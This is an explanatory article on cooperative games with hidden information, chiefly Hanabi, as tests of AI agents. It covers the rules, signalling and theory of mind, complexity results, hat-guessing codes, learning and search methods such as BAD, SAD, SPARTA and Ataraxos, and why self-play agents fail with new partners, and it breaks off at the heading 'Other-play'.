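# Cooperative games with hidden information and restricted communication as tests of AI agents

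## What are these games, and what does playing one involve?

In a cooperative game with hidden information and restricted communication, players win or lose as a team, each player sees only part of the situation, and the rules limit what players may tell one another. The best-known example in AI research is the card game Hanabi. Other examples are the card game The Mind and the word games Codenames and Decrypto. Researchers use these games to test whether an AI agent (a program that chooses its own actions) can work out what a teammate knows and how the teammate will interpret a signal.

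These games have three defining features. The players share one reward, so any result is equally good or bad for all of them. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) bases its definition of a team entirely on this shared interest, so members have no private goals and each prefers exactly what the team prefers. The games also have hidden information, meaning that some players can see facts about the game's state that others cannot. Finally, rules restrict what players may tell each other, how often they may communicate, or whether they may communicate at all.

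Poker lacks the shared reward. Its players hide their cards and reveal something about them through their bets, but each player wants the others to guess wrong, so a large bet may be a bluff. *LLM-Hanabi* (2025), a test of language models (programs trained to predict and produce text), cites the absence of deception as a reason for choosing Hanabi over such games. Opposed interests do, however, make it easier to prepare for an unknown player. A policy is a complete rule for what a player does after each history the player might have observed. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player can compute an equilibrium policy, and *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) points out that any such policy guarantees a certain result against every possible opponent. Team games offer no such guarantee, because the same policy can be excellent with one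 partner and useless with another.

Hanabi with all the cards face up is a closer comparison than chess, which has neither hidden information nor a shared reward. The players would still share a score, but one of them could plan everyone's moves, and nobody would need to work out what a teammate knows. The game would still be hard. *Evaluating and Modelling Hanabi-Playing Agents* (2017) notes that it is NP-complete even with perfect information, which means that no known algorithm solves large versions quickly.

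If instead the cards stayed hidden but the team could talk freely, each Hanabi player would read out the others' hands, and everyone would soon know everything except the order of the deck. The team could then act as a single player. More generally, Pynadath and Tambe proved that finding the best plan for a team that cannot communicate is NEXP-complete, which means the problem provably has no fast general algorithm. If messages are free, instant and reliable, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, as hard as planning for one agent with incomplete information.

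### The rules of Hanabi

The French designer Antoine Bauza published Hanabi in 2010. Two to five players build five stacks of cards, one for each colour (red, green, blue, yellow and white), and each stack must run in order from 1 to 5. The 50-card deck has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5 in each colour. Each player holds five cards in a game with two or three players, and four cards in a game with four or five. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see every hand except their own.

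The team starts with eight information tokens and three lives. On each turn a player must do one of three things.

- Give a hint. The player picks a teammate and a colour or a rank, and points out all the cards in that teammate's hand that match. At least one card must match, and the hint costs one token. It also carries negative information, since the cards left out do not have that colour or rank.
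- Discard a card. This recovers one token, and the player draws a replacement. A player cannot discard while the team has all eight tokens.
- Play a card. If it is the next card of its colour, it goes on the stack. If not, it goes to the discard pile and the team loses a life. The player draws a replacement in either case, and completing a stack with its 5 recovers a token if the team has fewer than eight.

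The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when every player has taken one more turn after somebody draws the last card. The score is the number of cards on the stacks, at most 25. Under the published rules, a team that loses its third life scores 0. Much early research instead counted the cards played before the loss, so a team that fails with 18 cards on the stacks scores 0 in one paper and 18 in another.

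A team has 25 cards to play, each with a colour and a rank, and too few hints to identify them all from the hints' literal content alone. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game: the eight it starts with, four from completed stacks (completing the fifth ends the game) and at most 17 from discards. Larger teams get fewer.

### One hint and what it conveys

An example from Bard and colleagues shows how players compensate for the limits on communication. Four players, Ann, Ben, Cara and Dev, take turns in that order, and it is Ann's turn. The red and blue stacks are empty, and the yellow stack already contains a 1. Ann sees that Ben holds a playable red 1 and a yellow 1, which is now useless. She also sees a blue 1 in Cara's hand. She knows nothing about her own cards.

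If Ann points out Ben's 1s, he learns which two cards are 1s but not which of them is safe to play. She points out his one red card instead. Ben literally learns only that this card is red and his others are not. Three of the ten red cards are 1s, so based on this alone, the chance that he can play it is about three in ten, ignoring the few red cards he can see elsewhere.

Ben can do better by asking why Ann chose this hint. She used a scarce token on it and passed over Cara's blue 1, which she would have had little reason to do unless Ben could use the card. This is pragmatic inference, which means working out what a speaker means from what they chose to say and what they could have said instead. It changes Ben's belief, the probabilities he assigns to what he cannot see. Suppose Ann is nine times as likely to give this hint if the red card is playable as she is if it is unplayable. Bayes'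 rule then multiplies the odds of 3 to 7 by nine, giving 27 to 7, or about 79 per cent. Ben may also notice that Ann named the colour when the rank would have been more direct, and suspect that he holds another 1 that he should not play.

Ben needs theory of mind to reason like this. Theory of mind is the ability to represent what another agent knows, believes or intends, and to use this to predict and act. Ben has to remember that Ann can see his card and that she knows he can't. A driver also uses theory of mind when he comes up behind stopped cars, can't see the crossing, and infers from the other drivers' behaviour that somebody is walking across. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) presents Hanabi as a more dynamic test of this ability in language models than the static tasks traditionally used in psychology.

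Experienced players use a more advanced move called the finesse. Suppose the white stack now needs its 2, both green 2s are in the discard pile, and Cara holds the red 2. Ann tells Cara that she has a 2. Cara, reasoning as Ben did, will assume it is the white 2 and try to play it. Ben can see that it is red and that playing it now would be a mistake. Ann's hint makes sense only if Ben himself holds the red 1 in a position he can guess, such as his most recently drawn card, and plays it before Cara's turn. If he does, Cara can play her red 2 after it, and Ann has used one token to get two cards played. To make this work, Ben has to predict Cara's false belief and work out why Ann would create it.

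### What the players have in common

Everybody at the table, not only the receiver, hears a spoken hint and knows that the others heard it too. This makes the hint common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which each student privately knows that the instructor will be late but may think that nobody else does. Once a student says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge.

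The same entry describes a puzzle about diners, some of whom have sauce on their faces. Each can see every face but their own, just as Hanabi players can see every hand but their own. The cook announces that at least one diner is messy and rings a bell repeatedly until the messy ones have wiped their faces. If there are two messy diners, each sees the other and waits at the first ring. Each then reasons that the other would have wiped their face at the first ring if they had seen only clean faces, so their own face must be messy too. Both wipe their faces at the second ring. They already knew that at least one diner was messy, but the cook's announcement let them learn from each other's inaction.

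Players also rely on conventions, which are shared ways of reading or choosing actions. A convention works because both partners follow it, though a different one could have worked too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), following the philosopher David Lewis, gives driving on the right in the United States as an example. In the finesse, the assumption that the missing card is the newest one can also be a convention. A group could agree on the oldest card instead, and a visitor who had learned to assume the newest would play the wrong card.

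### Codenames, Decrypto and The Mind

In Codenames, two teams compete to find their own words on a shared board. One player on each team gives one-word clues that should lead teammates to those words and away from the others. A team that picks one particular word loses immediately. Stephenson, Sidji and Ronval (2024) chose the game for *Codenames as a Benchmark for Large Language Models* because it requires both command of language and theory of mind.

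*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) uses a three-player version of the game Decrypto. Two teammates share four secret keywords, and one of them gives public hints from which the other must work out a three-digit code. An eavesdropper who does not know the keywords tries to guess the same code, so a good hint is clear to the teammate but obscure to the eavesdropper.

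In The Mind, players hold cards numbered from 1 to 100 and must lay them all down in ascending order, without turns, speech or gestures. Yang, Gudavalli and Hu (2026) gave a two-player version to people and AI models in *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI*. Each player has to guess their partner's lowest card, and the longer the partner waits, the higher that card probably is.

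The games differ most in how they let players communicate. In Hanabi, players choose from a small set of hints, each of which has a fixed literal meaning and uses up a shared token. In Codenames and Decrypto, players give clues in words, with a vast number to choose from and no fixed meaning beyond what a partner will associate with each. In The Mind, players can communicate only through when they play their cards. Codenames and Decrypto also include opponents, so only teammates share a reward.

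### The formal model

Mathematicians and computer scientists describe such a team as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The definition comes from Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a paper that first appeared in 2000. It has these parts:

- a set S of states, with a starting state;
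- for each of m agents, a set of actions, from which agent i picks aⁱ at each step;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a¹, …, aᵐ), which give the chance that state s′ follows state s when the agents take those actions;
- one reward R(s, a¹, …, aᵐ) for the whole team;
- for each agent, a set of observations, with probabilities O(o¹, …, oᵐ | a¹, …, aᵐ, s′) that the agents receive observations o¹ to oᵐ.

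In Hanabi, the state consists of all the players' hands, the order of the deck, the stacks, the discards, the hint tokens and the remaining lives. Each player sees everything except their own cards and the order of the deck. Giving a hint is an ordinary action, like playing or discarding a card. Players waiting for their turn have only one action, which does nothing.

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, write agent i's policy as πⁱ(aⁱ | τⁱ), the probability of action aⁱ given τⁱ, the agent's own history of observations and actions. The agents' goal is to find the joint policy π = (π¹, …, πᵐ) with the highest expected total reward J(π). This is hard because, although the players may agree on π before the game, each must then act on its own history, without access to the state or to anyone else's history. With one agent, the model reduces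 to the ordinary partially observable problem.

A policy must give an action after every possible history, but those actions need not be sensible. "Discard the oldest card whenever the rules allow it, and otherwise play it" is a complete policy for Hanabi, though a terrible one. Advice such as "hint at the 1s first" is not a complete policy, because it covers only some histories.

Researchers evaluate policies in two main ways. In self-play, the same policy fills every seat during training or testing, as when a program learns two-player Hanabi by playing both hands. In cross-play, separately trained or different agents are tested together. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained twelve Hanabi agents with each of several methods, then paired agents trained by the same method. They regard this as an easy first check, because if agents from separate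 runs of the same method cannot cooperate with one another, they are unlikely to cooperate with people.

### How Hanabi became a research problem

The theory behind the game predates it. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner published an economic theory of teams in 1971, and Pynadath and Tambe extended it to include explicit messages and events that unfold over time. Bernstein and colleagues considered machines, such as two robots that push a box together and lose pushing time whenever they stop to communicate.

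Hanabi won the Spiel des Jahres, the main German board game prize, in 2013, and the first research papers on programs that play it appeared in 2015. One of them, by Hirotaka Osawa, found that simulated players who tried to recognise their partner's intention did better than players with fixed strategies. In 2017, *Evaluating and Modelling Hanabi-Playing Agents* explained why the game appeals to researchers. The shared score discourages greedy play, since helping a teammate to score can be better than making a risky play yourself. Players communicate through well-defined actions that use up a resource, and no player sees the whole game state.

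Bard and colleagues, most of them at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed Hanabi as a general challenge for the field in 2019, partly because good signalling is hard to learn. A team can settle into a poor equilibrium in which nobody signals or listens for signals, and no player can improve the result by changing alone. The meaning of a hint also depends on every other situation in which the team would give the same hint, so a program that tries out one new signal at a time can misjudge how useful it is. And because Hanabi has no separate channel for messages, every signal uses a turn that the player could have spent on something else.

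The other part concerned people. Bard and colleagues observed that beginners start to signal playable cards in their first game and confidently play cards that they can only partly identify. Written guides for advanced players justify conventions by what a teammate will believe. Bard and colleagues took this as a sign that theory of mind is central to how people learn the game. The evidence is informal, and they concede that the point is hard to quantify. It is also about human play, so it doesn't show whether a program could reach a high score another way.

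They set two challenges. The first was to learn a strong joint policy through self-play, where hand-written programs still beat most learning programs at the time. The second was ad hoc teamwork, which means playing well with an unfamiliar partner of any kind. To test this, they recommended letting an agent watch ten games its future teammates had played among themselves, scoring it on a single game with them, and repeating this at least a thousand times. They also released free software for the game. By default, it tracks what past hints have revealed about each card, so an agent does not have to remember it.

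## Why is a good team strategy hard to find, and how did programs find one?

In self-play, the partners can agree before the game on a complete policy for every seat and rely on one another to follow it exactly, so nobody has to guess how a stranger will play. They still have to find a joint policy with a high expected score among all those they could agree on. For five-player Hanabi, a hand-written code from 2015 came within a fifth of a point of players who cheat by looking at their own cards. Such codes help little with two players, and programs first averaged more than 24.5 points out of 25 in that version at the end of 2019.

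### How hard the general problem is

Bernstein and colleagues put the problem as a yes-or-no question: given a Dec-POMDP, a number of steps T and a target K, is there a joint policy whose expected total reward over T steps is at least K? This is called the finite-horizon problem because T is fixed. For one agent who sees the whole state, it is P-complete, so an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time. For one agent who sees part of the state, it is PSPACE-complete, and exact algorithms take exponential time in the worst case. For two or more agents with separate observations, it is NEXP-complete. An algorithm can write down a proposed joint policy and check its expected score in exponential time, but finding a good one will most likely take doubly exponential time in the worst case.

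If a player receives one of two observations at each step and then picks one of two actions, a policy for ten steps must specify an action for each of 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 possible histories. There are 2²⁰⁴⁶ such policies, a number with 616 digits, and a team of two has the square of that number.

A single agent with partial observations has just as many policies to choose from, but it can work out its belief after each history and pick the best action there, without asking what it would have done after some other history. A team can't do this, because Ann's best action depends on what Ben will do. Ben can't tell which of several histories Ann has seen, so his best response depends on what she would have done after each of them.

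Bernstein and colleagues' proof illustrates this dependence by turning a tiling puzzle into a team game. The puzzle is to fill a large square grid with tiles from a given set of types, following rules about which types may lie side by side or one above the other. The game picks two squares at random and shows one to each player, who then names a tile type without knowing the partner's square. The team loses a point if the two squares are the same and the tiles differ, if the squares are neighbours and the tiles break the rules, or if the top left corner gets the wrong tile. The players can rule out a loss only if both have memorised the same correct tiling of the entire grid. So the right answer for one square depends on the answers for all the others, although each player names only one tile per game. The game is also short compared with the puzzle, since 40 coin flips are enough to pick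 two squares from a grid of more than a million.

This result concerns the hardest problems of the type, so it does not prove that Hanabi, a single game of fixed size, is too hard to solve. Some special cases are easier. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), one version of the problem is only NP-complete when each agent's part of the world changes independently of the others' and each agent observes only its own part. Hanabi does not meet these conditions, because its players draw from one deck, build on the same stacks, and give hints to change what a teammate knows.

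### Why partners have to change together

A much smaller game shows why step-by-step improvement fails. Ann sees a card that is red or black with equal probability and raises her left or right hand. Ben sees only the hand and names the colour. If Ann raises her left hand for red and Ben reads it that way, they always win. The opposite code works equally well. But if only one of them switches codes, they always lose.

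Now suppose they start with no code. Ann always raises her left hand, Ben always says "red", and they win half the time. If only Ann starts to signal, Ben still says "red" and they still win half the time. If only Ben starts to pay attention, he learns nothing, because Ann always raises the same hand. In Hanabi, a player who starts signalling alone makes the team do worse, because a hint the partner doesn't read still uses up a token and a turn.

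Changing one signal also affects the others. If Ann starts giving a familiar hint in one more situation, that hint becomes weaker evidence in every situation where she already used it.

In reinforcement learning, a program plays many games and gradually shifts towards the actions that led to higher scores. Bard and colleagues tested two general-purpose learners on Hanabi. Rainbow, which trained on 100 million turns, averaged 20.64 points with two players and 15.26 with five. Their actor-critic agent, ACHA, trained on more than 20 billion turns and averaged 22.73 with two players and 16.80 with five. SmartBot, a hand-written program that tracks what everyone publicly knows, scored higher than both at every team size.

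ACHA's results also depended on training dozens of agents side by side and letting weaker ones copy from stronger ones. When Bard and colleagues instead trained 50 two-player agents separately, about a third stayed below 15 points and seemed to have stopped improving. Agents with similar scores had often settled on different conventions. One used colour hints to mark the teammate's fourth card as safe to discard, while another used the choice of colour to indicate which card to play.

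Rainbow's runs, by contrast, all learned nearly the same strategy. The agents mostly hinted at ranks, typically to signal that the newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues suspect this is partly because Rainbow has no memory beyond the last action, which leaves it far fewer strategies to find.

### A code borrowed from hat puzzles

People who design a policy by hand can change every player's part at once. The most successful hand-written Hanabi programs do this with an idea from a puzzle. Five people each wear a red or a blue hat. They see every hat but their own and guess their own colours aloud, one after another. If they guess at random, an average of 2.5 are right. They can raise the average to 4.5 by agreeing that the first speaker will say "blue" if she sees an odd number of blue hats and "red" if she sees an even number. She is right only half the time, but each of the others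 sees three of the four hats she counted, and can deduce their own colour by comparing the number of blue hats among those three with her answer.

Cox, De Silva and colleagues (2015), in *How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display*, treated each hand in five-player Hanabi as a hat with eight possible colours. The "colour" is a number that stands for a recommended action:

- 0, 1, 2 and 3 mean play the first, second, third or fourth card;
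- 4, 5, 6 and 7 mean discard the first, second, third or fourth card.

A fixed list of priorities determines the number. The first priority is to play a playable 5, then to play the lowest playable card, then to discard a card the team has already played, and then to discard the highest card the team can do without. The list depends only on the hand and the cards on the table, so everyone who can see a hand assigns it the same number.

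The player giving a hint chooses one of four teammates and either a rank hint or a colour hint, which makes eight possible messages. A rank hint to the first, second, third or fourth teammate in turn order means 0, 1, 2 or 3, and a colour hint to them means 4, 5, 6 or 7 in the same order.

Suppose Ann is about to give a hint, and Ben, Cara, Dev and Eli follow her in that order. She looks at their hands and finds these recommendations:

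| Player | Number | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | 2 | Play the third card |
| Cara | 5 | Discard the second card |
| Dev | 0 | Play the first card |
| Eli | 6 | Discard the third card |

The numbers add up to 13. Ann divides by 8 and keeps the remainder, 5, so she gives a colour hint to her second teammate, Cara. Naming any of Cara's colours would send the same message.

Ben does not know his own number, but he sees the hands of Cara, Dev and Eli, and their numbers add up to 5 + 0 + 6 = 11. He subtracts this from Ann's 5 and gets −6. Working modulo 8, he adds 8 and arrives at 2, so he should play his third card. Cara, Dev and Eli do the same with the hands they can see. In general, if rᵢ is the recommendation for listener i and g is the number Ann sends, the listener computes

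rᵢ ≡ g − (sum of the other listeners' recommendations) (mod 8).

Ann's message can take only eight values, so it carries three bits of information. An ordinary hint mostly helps the player who receives it. With the code, each of the four listeners gets a full three-bit recommendation from the same message, because each already knows three of the four numbers and is missing a different one. None of them has to work out why Ann chose this hint, as Ben did in the example of the red 1.

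A recommendation can go out of date when a teammate plays a card. If Ben and Dev both hold a red 2, Ann may recommend that both play it, and the second play will fail. Cox and colleagues therefore had players follow a recommendation to play only if nobody has played a card since the hint, or if one teammate has and the team has made fewer than two errors. Otherwise, the player gives a new hint if a token is available and discards if not. Across a million simulated games, the strategy averaged 23.00 points and the team never lost its third life.

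In a more elaborate version, the number identifies a card instead of recommending an action. For each hand, the players agree which card is most likely to be playable and use public information to list every card it could still be. They divide this list into eight groups, and the number identifies one group. One group holds all the useless cards, and as many of the other groups as possible hold a single card. One hint therefore often identifies a card completely, and two hints always do, unless the card is useless. This version averaged 24.68 points and got a perfect score in 76 per cent of games. Players who looked at their own cards and followed the same priorities for acting averaged 24.87. Even they could not score 25 every time, because some deck orders, such as one with all the 1s at the bottom, make that impossible.

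The programmer Jeff Wu later wrote a version for two to five players called WTFWThat. *Hat-game strategies in Hanabi* (2018), a blog post by another author of Hanabi programs, explains how it conveys more information with each hint. The meaning of a hint depends on whether it names a colour or a rank, and also on whether it includes the leftmost card. This gives at least three distinguishable hints per teammate instead of two, so a player with three teammates can choose from nine messages, and often twelve. Bard and colleagues measured average scores of 24.20 with three players, 24.83 with four and 24.89 with five. With five players, WTFWThat had a perfect score in 91.5 per cent of games. With two players it averaged only 19.45, because there is just one listener and a hint can no longer inform several players at once.

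By 2018, five-player Hanabi had a nearly perfect policy, but people had come up with the idea behind it. Bard and colleagues' learning programs, which had to discover conventions by trial and error, scored about eight or more points lower.

### BAD: learning with a public belief

Researchers made faster progress on learning with two players. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced BAD, a method that lets a program try out a whole convention at once. BAD relies on the public belief, the probabilities that someone would assign to the hidden cards if they knew only what is common knowledge. Every player can compute it, and they all get the same result.

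A turn goes as follows.

1. The program looks at the public belief and chooses a partial policy, which is an instruction for every set of cards that the acting player might be able to see.
2. The acting player looks at the cards she really sees and carries out the matching instruction.
3. Everyone knows the partial policy and observes the action. They rule out all the cases in which the policy would have led to a different action, and rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

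Suppose the public belief gives Ben's newest card a 30 per cent chance of being playable, and the partial policy is "hint red if the card is playable, otherwise discard". If Ann hints red, everyone, including Ben, raises that probability to 100 per cent. Under the policy "hint red whatever you see", the same hint would leave it at 30 per cent, apart from any effect of the hint's literal content. The program therefore evaluates the hint together with the situations in which Ann would not have given it. Ben's interpretation changes at the same time as Ann's behaviour, which removes the obstacle in the game with the raised hands.

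In effect, an imaginary coordinator who sees no private cards hands out the instructions, which turns the team's problem into a problem for one agent, with the public belief as part of its state. Foerster and colleagues took this idea from earlier work in control theory by Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis and adapted it to a much larger problem. Players must vary their behaviour at random to learn, but their teammates can interpret their signals only if that behaviour is predictable. BAD therefore chooses at random between partial policies, using a random seed that all players share, so everyone knows which policy is in force even during exploration.

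The exact calculation is too large for Hanabi because two players can begin with about 6.2 × 10¹³ combinations of hands. BAD instead keeps separate probabilities for each card, as if the cards were nearly independent, and estimates each update from a few thousand sampled hands.

Over 100,000 two-player games, BAD averaged 24.17 points under lenient scoring, which lets a team keep its points after losing its third life, and 58.6 per cent of its games were perfect. Under the published rules it averaged 23.92, against 22.99 for SmartBot and 22.56 for FireFlower, a hand-written program that follows human-style conventions. Foerster and colleagues also trained an ordinary network with a memory, giving it careful card counts but no inference from teammates' actions. It averaged 23.92 under the lenient scoring, so BAD's Bayesian update accounts for about a quarter of a point.

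People can partly interpret the conventions BAD learned. A hint of red or yellow usually meant that the teammate's newest card was playable, and the teammate played that card next in more than 80 per cent of cases. BAD also sometimes tried to play a card that did not fit, giving up a life to convey information. Foerster and colleagues estimate that the players got roughly 40 per cent of their information about their cards from conventions, and the rest from card counts and the literal content of hints. Nothing about the colours red and yellow suggests the newest card, so a partner from outside the team would have no reason to read the hints this way.

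A policy can score highly without being the best possible. According to *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* (2021), BAD cannot solve even game E of the Tiny Hanabi Suite, a set of very small cooperative games. The paper's own method can find optimal policies but is much harder to scale to a game as large as Hanabi.

### SAD: exploring without confusing the partner

BAD needs an explicit public belief, and updating that belief requires expert knowledge of the game's rules. Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a simpler way to deal with random exploration. Many learning programs usually take the greedy action, the one they currently rate highest, but occasionally explore by taking a random one. Their teammates see the action but cannot tell whether it was greedy or random.

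Random exploration does the most damage to signals that a player seldom needs. Two-player Hanabi has 20 possible actions (five plays, five discards and ten hints). Suppose Ann reserves a certain hint for a situation that occurs on one turn in 100, and acts at random 10 per cent of the time. In 10,000 turns the situation comes up 100 times, and she gives the hint in about 90 of them. On the other 9,900 turns she gives it by accident about 50 times. A teammate who sees the hint can therefore be only about 65 per cent sure that the situation has arisen, but could be certain if Ann never explored. As a result, a convention that would work well without exploration can look mediocre throughout training.

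The Simplified Action Decoder, or SAD, gives each player two actions per turn during training. The game carries out one of them, which may be random. The other is the greedy action, which doesn't affect the game but is shown to teammates as an extra input, so they can learn what the player's intended actions mean while the player continues to experiment. After training, the players stop exploring and always take the greedy action, so they no longer need the extra input, which the game's rules would forbid.

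SAD also does not use BAD's explicit calculations. Each player has a recurrent network, a neural network that carries a memory from turn to turn, and this network forms its own summary of what past actions imply. Programmers can optionally help it by also training it to predict hidden facts about the game. Hu and Foerster reported the best results for a learning method with every team size from two to five. Facebook AI (2019), the laboratory behind the work, gives SAD's two-player average as 24.08, so the simpler method scored slightly higher than BAD, which averaged 23.92.

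### SPARTA: searching during the game

A trained network has to handle every situation with the same weights, and it sometimes chooses clearly poor actions. Chess and Go programs correct such errors by searching, or simulating possible moves before choosing one. *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2020) adapted search to teams in a method called SPARTA. The players first agree on a complete policy, called the blueprint, which can come from a learning program or hand-written rules.

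In the simplest version, only one player searches, and the rest always follow the blueprint. Suppose Ann is the searcher. She keeps a list of the hands she could be holding. Ben can see her hand, so whenever he acts, she crosses off every hand for which the blueprint would have had him act differently. On her turn, she tests each possible action by sampling hands from the list and simulating the rest of the game many times, with everyone following the blueprint. She then chooses the action with the highest average score.

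Lerer and colleagues proved that this search cannot lower the team's expected score below the blueprint's, apart from an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of simulations. With one player searching, SmartBot's average score in two-player games rose from 22.99 to 24.21, which was higher than any learning program had achieved without search.

Searching becomes harder if Ben wants to do it too. If he assumes Ann's last action came from the blueprint when she chose it by searching, he might rule out the hand he is really holding. To avoid this, he must repeat her search for every hand he could be holding and keep only the hands for which it produces the action she took. Ann must then do the same for Ben's search, which requires her to reconstruct what he believed. She may see that he has no red 5, but if he thinks he might have one, she has to account for how that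 affects his choice.

At the start of a two-player game, this can mean repeating a search for nearly ten million possible hands. The players therefore agree in advance on how many possible hands they will consider. They can also postpone the calculation, because later hints rule out many of the possibilities. One hint may cut ten million hands to 100,000, and the next may cut them further. Once the number falls below the limit, the players do the postponed calculation. Until then, a player who cannot interpret a teammate's search follows the blueprint. The limit and the number of possibilities are common knowledge, so everyone knows who is searching. With a limit of 10,000, players could search on 86 per cent of turns.

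With SAD as the blueprint and both players searching, SPARTA averaged 24.61 points out of 25, up from 24.08. Lerer and colleagues also improved on the best scores for larger teams. Facebook AI described the program as the first to exceed elite human performance, based on the opinion of experienced players who had evaluated it. All the reported scores come from self-play.

Each SPARTA simulation assumes that everybody returns to the blueprint after the action being considered, so the search can miss an unusual action that helps only if a teammate also responds unusually, as in the finesse. *Self-Explaining Deviations for Coordination* (2022) addressed this with a search for such pairs of departures from the blueprint. In games with 200 situations that suited a finesse, using the new search only at those moments raised the average score from 17.52 to between 18.36 and 18.58, depending on the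 version. *Joint Policy Search for Multi-agent Collaboration with Imperfect Information* (2020) also tries combined changes to several players' policies, but does so before the game begins. It keeps the best changes and saves time by recalculating only how each change affects the chance of reaching later situations.

SPARTA is also limited to evaluating the next action. In *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, Fickinger, Hu and colleagues (2021) replaced SPARTA's tables of action values with further training of the network during play, which let several players search two or more moves ahead.

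### Self-play results from 2025 and 2026

The highest recent scores come from Ataraxos, the program presented in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) developed it mainly for the board game Stratego and also trained it on Hanabi. It combines the elements of the earlier programs with less computation. One network learns a policy through self-play. It starts with large changes and a strong penalty that keeps its choices varied, then reduces both over time, because unchecked learning in games with hidden information tends to cycle through strategies without settling. A separate belief network learns from the finished policy's games to generate likely hidden cards, so the program does not have to list every possible hand. During a game, Ataraxos simulates each action on a sample of these cards, then adjusts its policy for that one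 decision as it would in training.

The table gives average scores in self-play. BAD's figure is the one under the published rules.

| Program | Method | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | Hand-written rules | 22.99 | 23.12 | 22.19 | 20.25 | Bard and colleagues |
| WTFWThat | Hat-guessing code | 19.45 | 24.20 | 24.83 | 24.89 | Bard and colleagues |
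| Rainbow | Learning, 100 million turns | 20.64 | 18.71 | 18.00 | 15.26 | Bard and colleagues |
| ACHA | Learning, over 20 billion turns | 22.73 | 20.24 | 21.57 | 16.80 | Bard and colleagues |
| BAD | Learning with public belief | 23.92 | – | – | – | Bard and colleagues |
| SAD | Learning with greedy actions shown | 24.08 | – | – | – | Facebook AI |
| SPARTA with SAD | Learning and search | 24.61 | – | – | – | Lerer and colleagues |
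| Ataraxos | Learning and search | 24.65 | 24.86 | 24.85 | 24.41 | Sokota and colleagues |

With two players, Ataraxos scores only 0.04 points more than SPARTA on average. Near the maximum of 25 points, the share of perfect games is more informative than the average score. Ataraxos played a perfect game 77.5 per cent of the time with two players, compared with 58.6 per cent for BAD. Ataraxos also needed about a hundredth of the computing power of the previous two-player record holder.

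Sokota and colleagues describe their results as a new state of the art for every team size, but they compare Ataraxos only with earlier learning programs. WTFWThat, which uses a code that people worked out by hand before 2019, still does better in the five-player game, the setting that suits the code best. Its average is almost half a point higher, and it had a perfect score in 91.5 per cent of games, compared with 58 per cent for Ataraxos. With four players the two are practically level. The five-player result suggests that learning programs have not yet found every way a team of five can use a hint.

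All the learning programs in the table train separately for each team size, partly because the list of possible actions changes, from 20 with two players to 48 with five. R3D2, the program in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025), represents the game in text instead, so a single network can handle any number of players. In tests of versions of R3D2 with three, four and five players, scores fell as teams grew but stayed above 15. R3D2 did slightly worse in self-play than the two more conventional learning methods in the comparison. When separately trained copies played together, its scores also stayed above 15, whereas those of the other two methods collapsed.

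## Why do programs that play almost perfectly fail with new partners?

In self-play, both players are copies of one policy, so they share all its conventions. A convention that no outsider could guess therefore scores just as well as an obvious one, and separate runs of the same training may settle on different conventions. The resulting programs play almost perfectly with themselves but badly with each other. Since 2020, researchers have found several ways to make separate runs agree. In two-player Hanabi, programs trained with the best of these methods score almost as well when paired with a partner trained by the same method as they do in self-play, but partners trained by other methods are still a problem.

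### The lever game

Hu and colleagues illustrate the failure with a game for two strangers. Each pulls one of the same ten levers without knowing the other's choice. They score 1 point if they both pull the same one of nine levers, 0.9 if they both pull the tenth, and nothing if they pull different levers.

During self-play, one of the nine better levers gets a few more matches than the others by luck. Both copies then choose it more often, which produces more matches, until they always pull it and earn 1 point. Separate training runs can settle on different levers, so players from two independent runs match only about one time in nine and average 0.11 points. They would earn 0.9 every time if both pulled the tenth lever, and each can work this out alone because it is the only lever that differs from all the rest. Self-play never settles on the tenth lever because partners who are sure to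 match can earn more by choosing one of the other nine.

The argument applies only if the nine levers have no labels or positions that could help the players choose. Two people in front of a real row of levers might both pick the leftmost one because its position makes it a focal point.

### How far scores fall in Hanabi

Hanabi offers many more conventions to disagree about. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with SAD, a method that shows teammates each player's intended action during training. The agents averaged 23.97 points with themselves and 2.52 with one another. One agent named a particular colour to tell its partner to discard the first card in its hand, but another took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card. Misreadings like this can bring the average down so far because a team that loses all three lives also loses its whole score.

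The size of the drop depends on which runs are paired. The twelve agents had four network designs. In *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) trained ten SAD agents that differed only in their random seeds, and these averaged 14.12 in cross-play. Small changes in training also affect the score. When Hu and colleagues had their SAD agents learn to predict whether each of their cards was playable, cross-play rose from 2.52 to 17.65, probably because the extra task made the agents rely more on facts about the cards.

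With more players, the members of a team can all be unfamiliar with one another. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) reports results for agents trained with independent PPO, a standard learning method, and a typical exploration setting. The agents scored above 24 in self-play at every team size, but in cross-play they averaged 15.45 with two players, 3.57 with three, and about 0.3 with four or five.

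### Other-play

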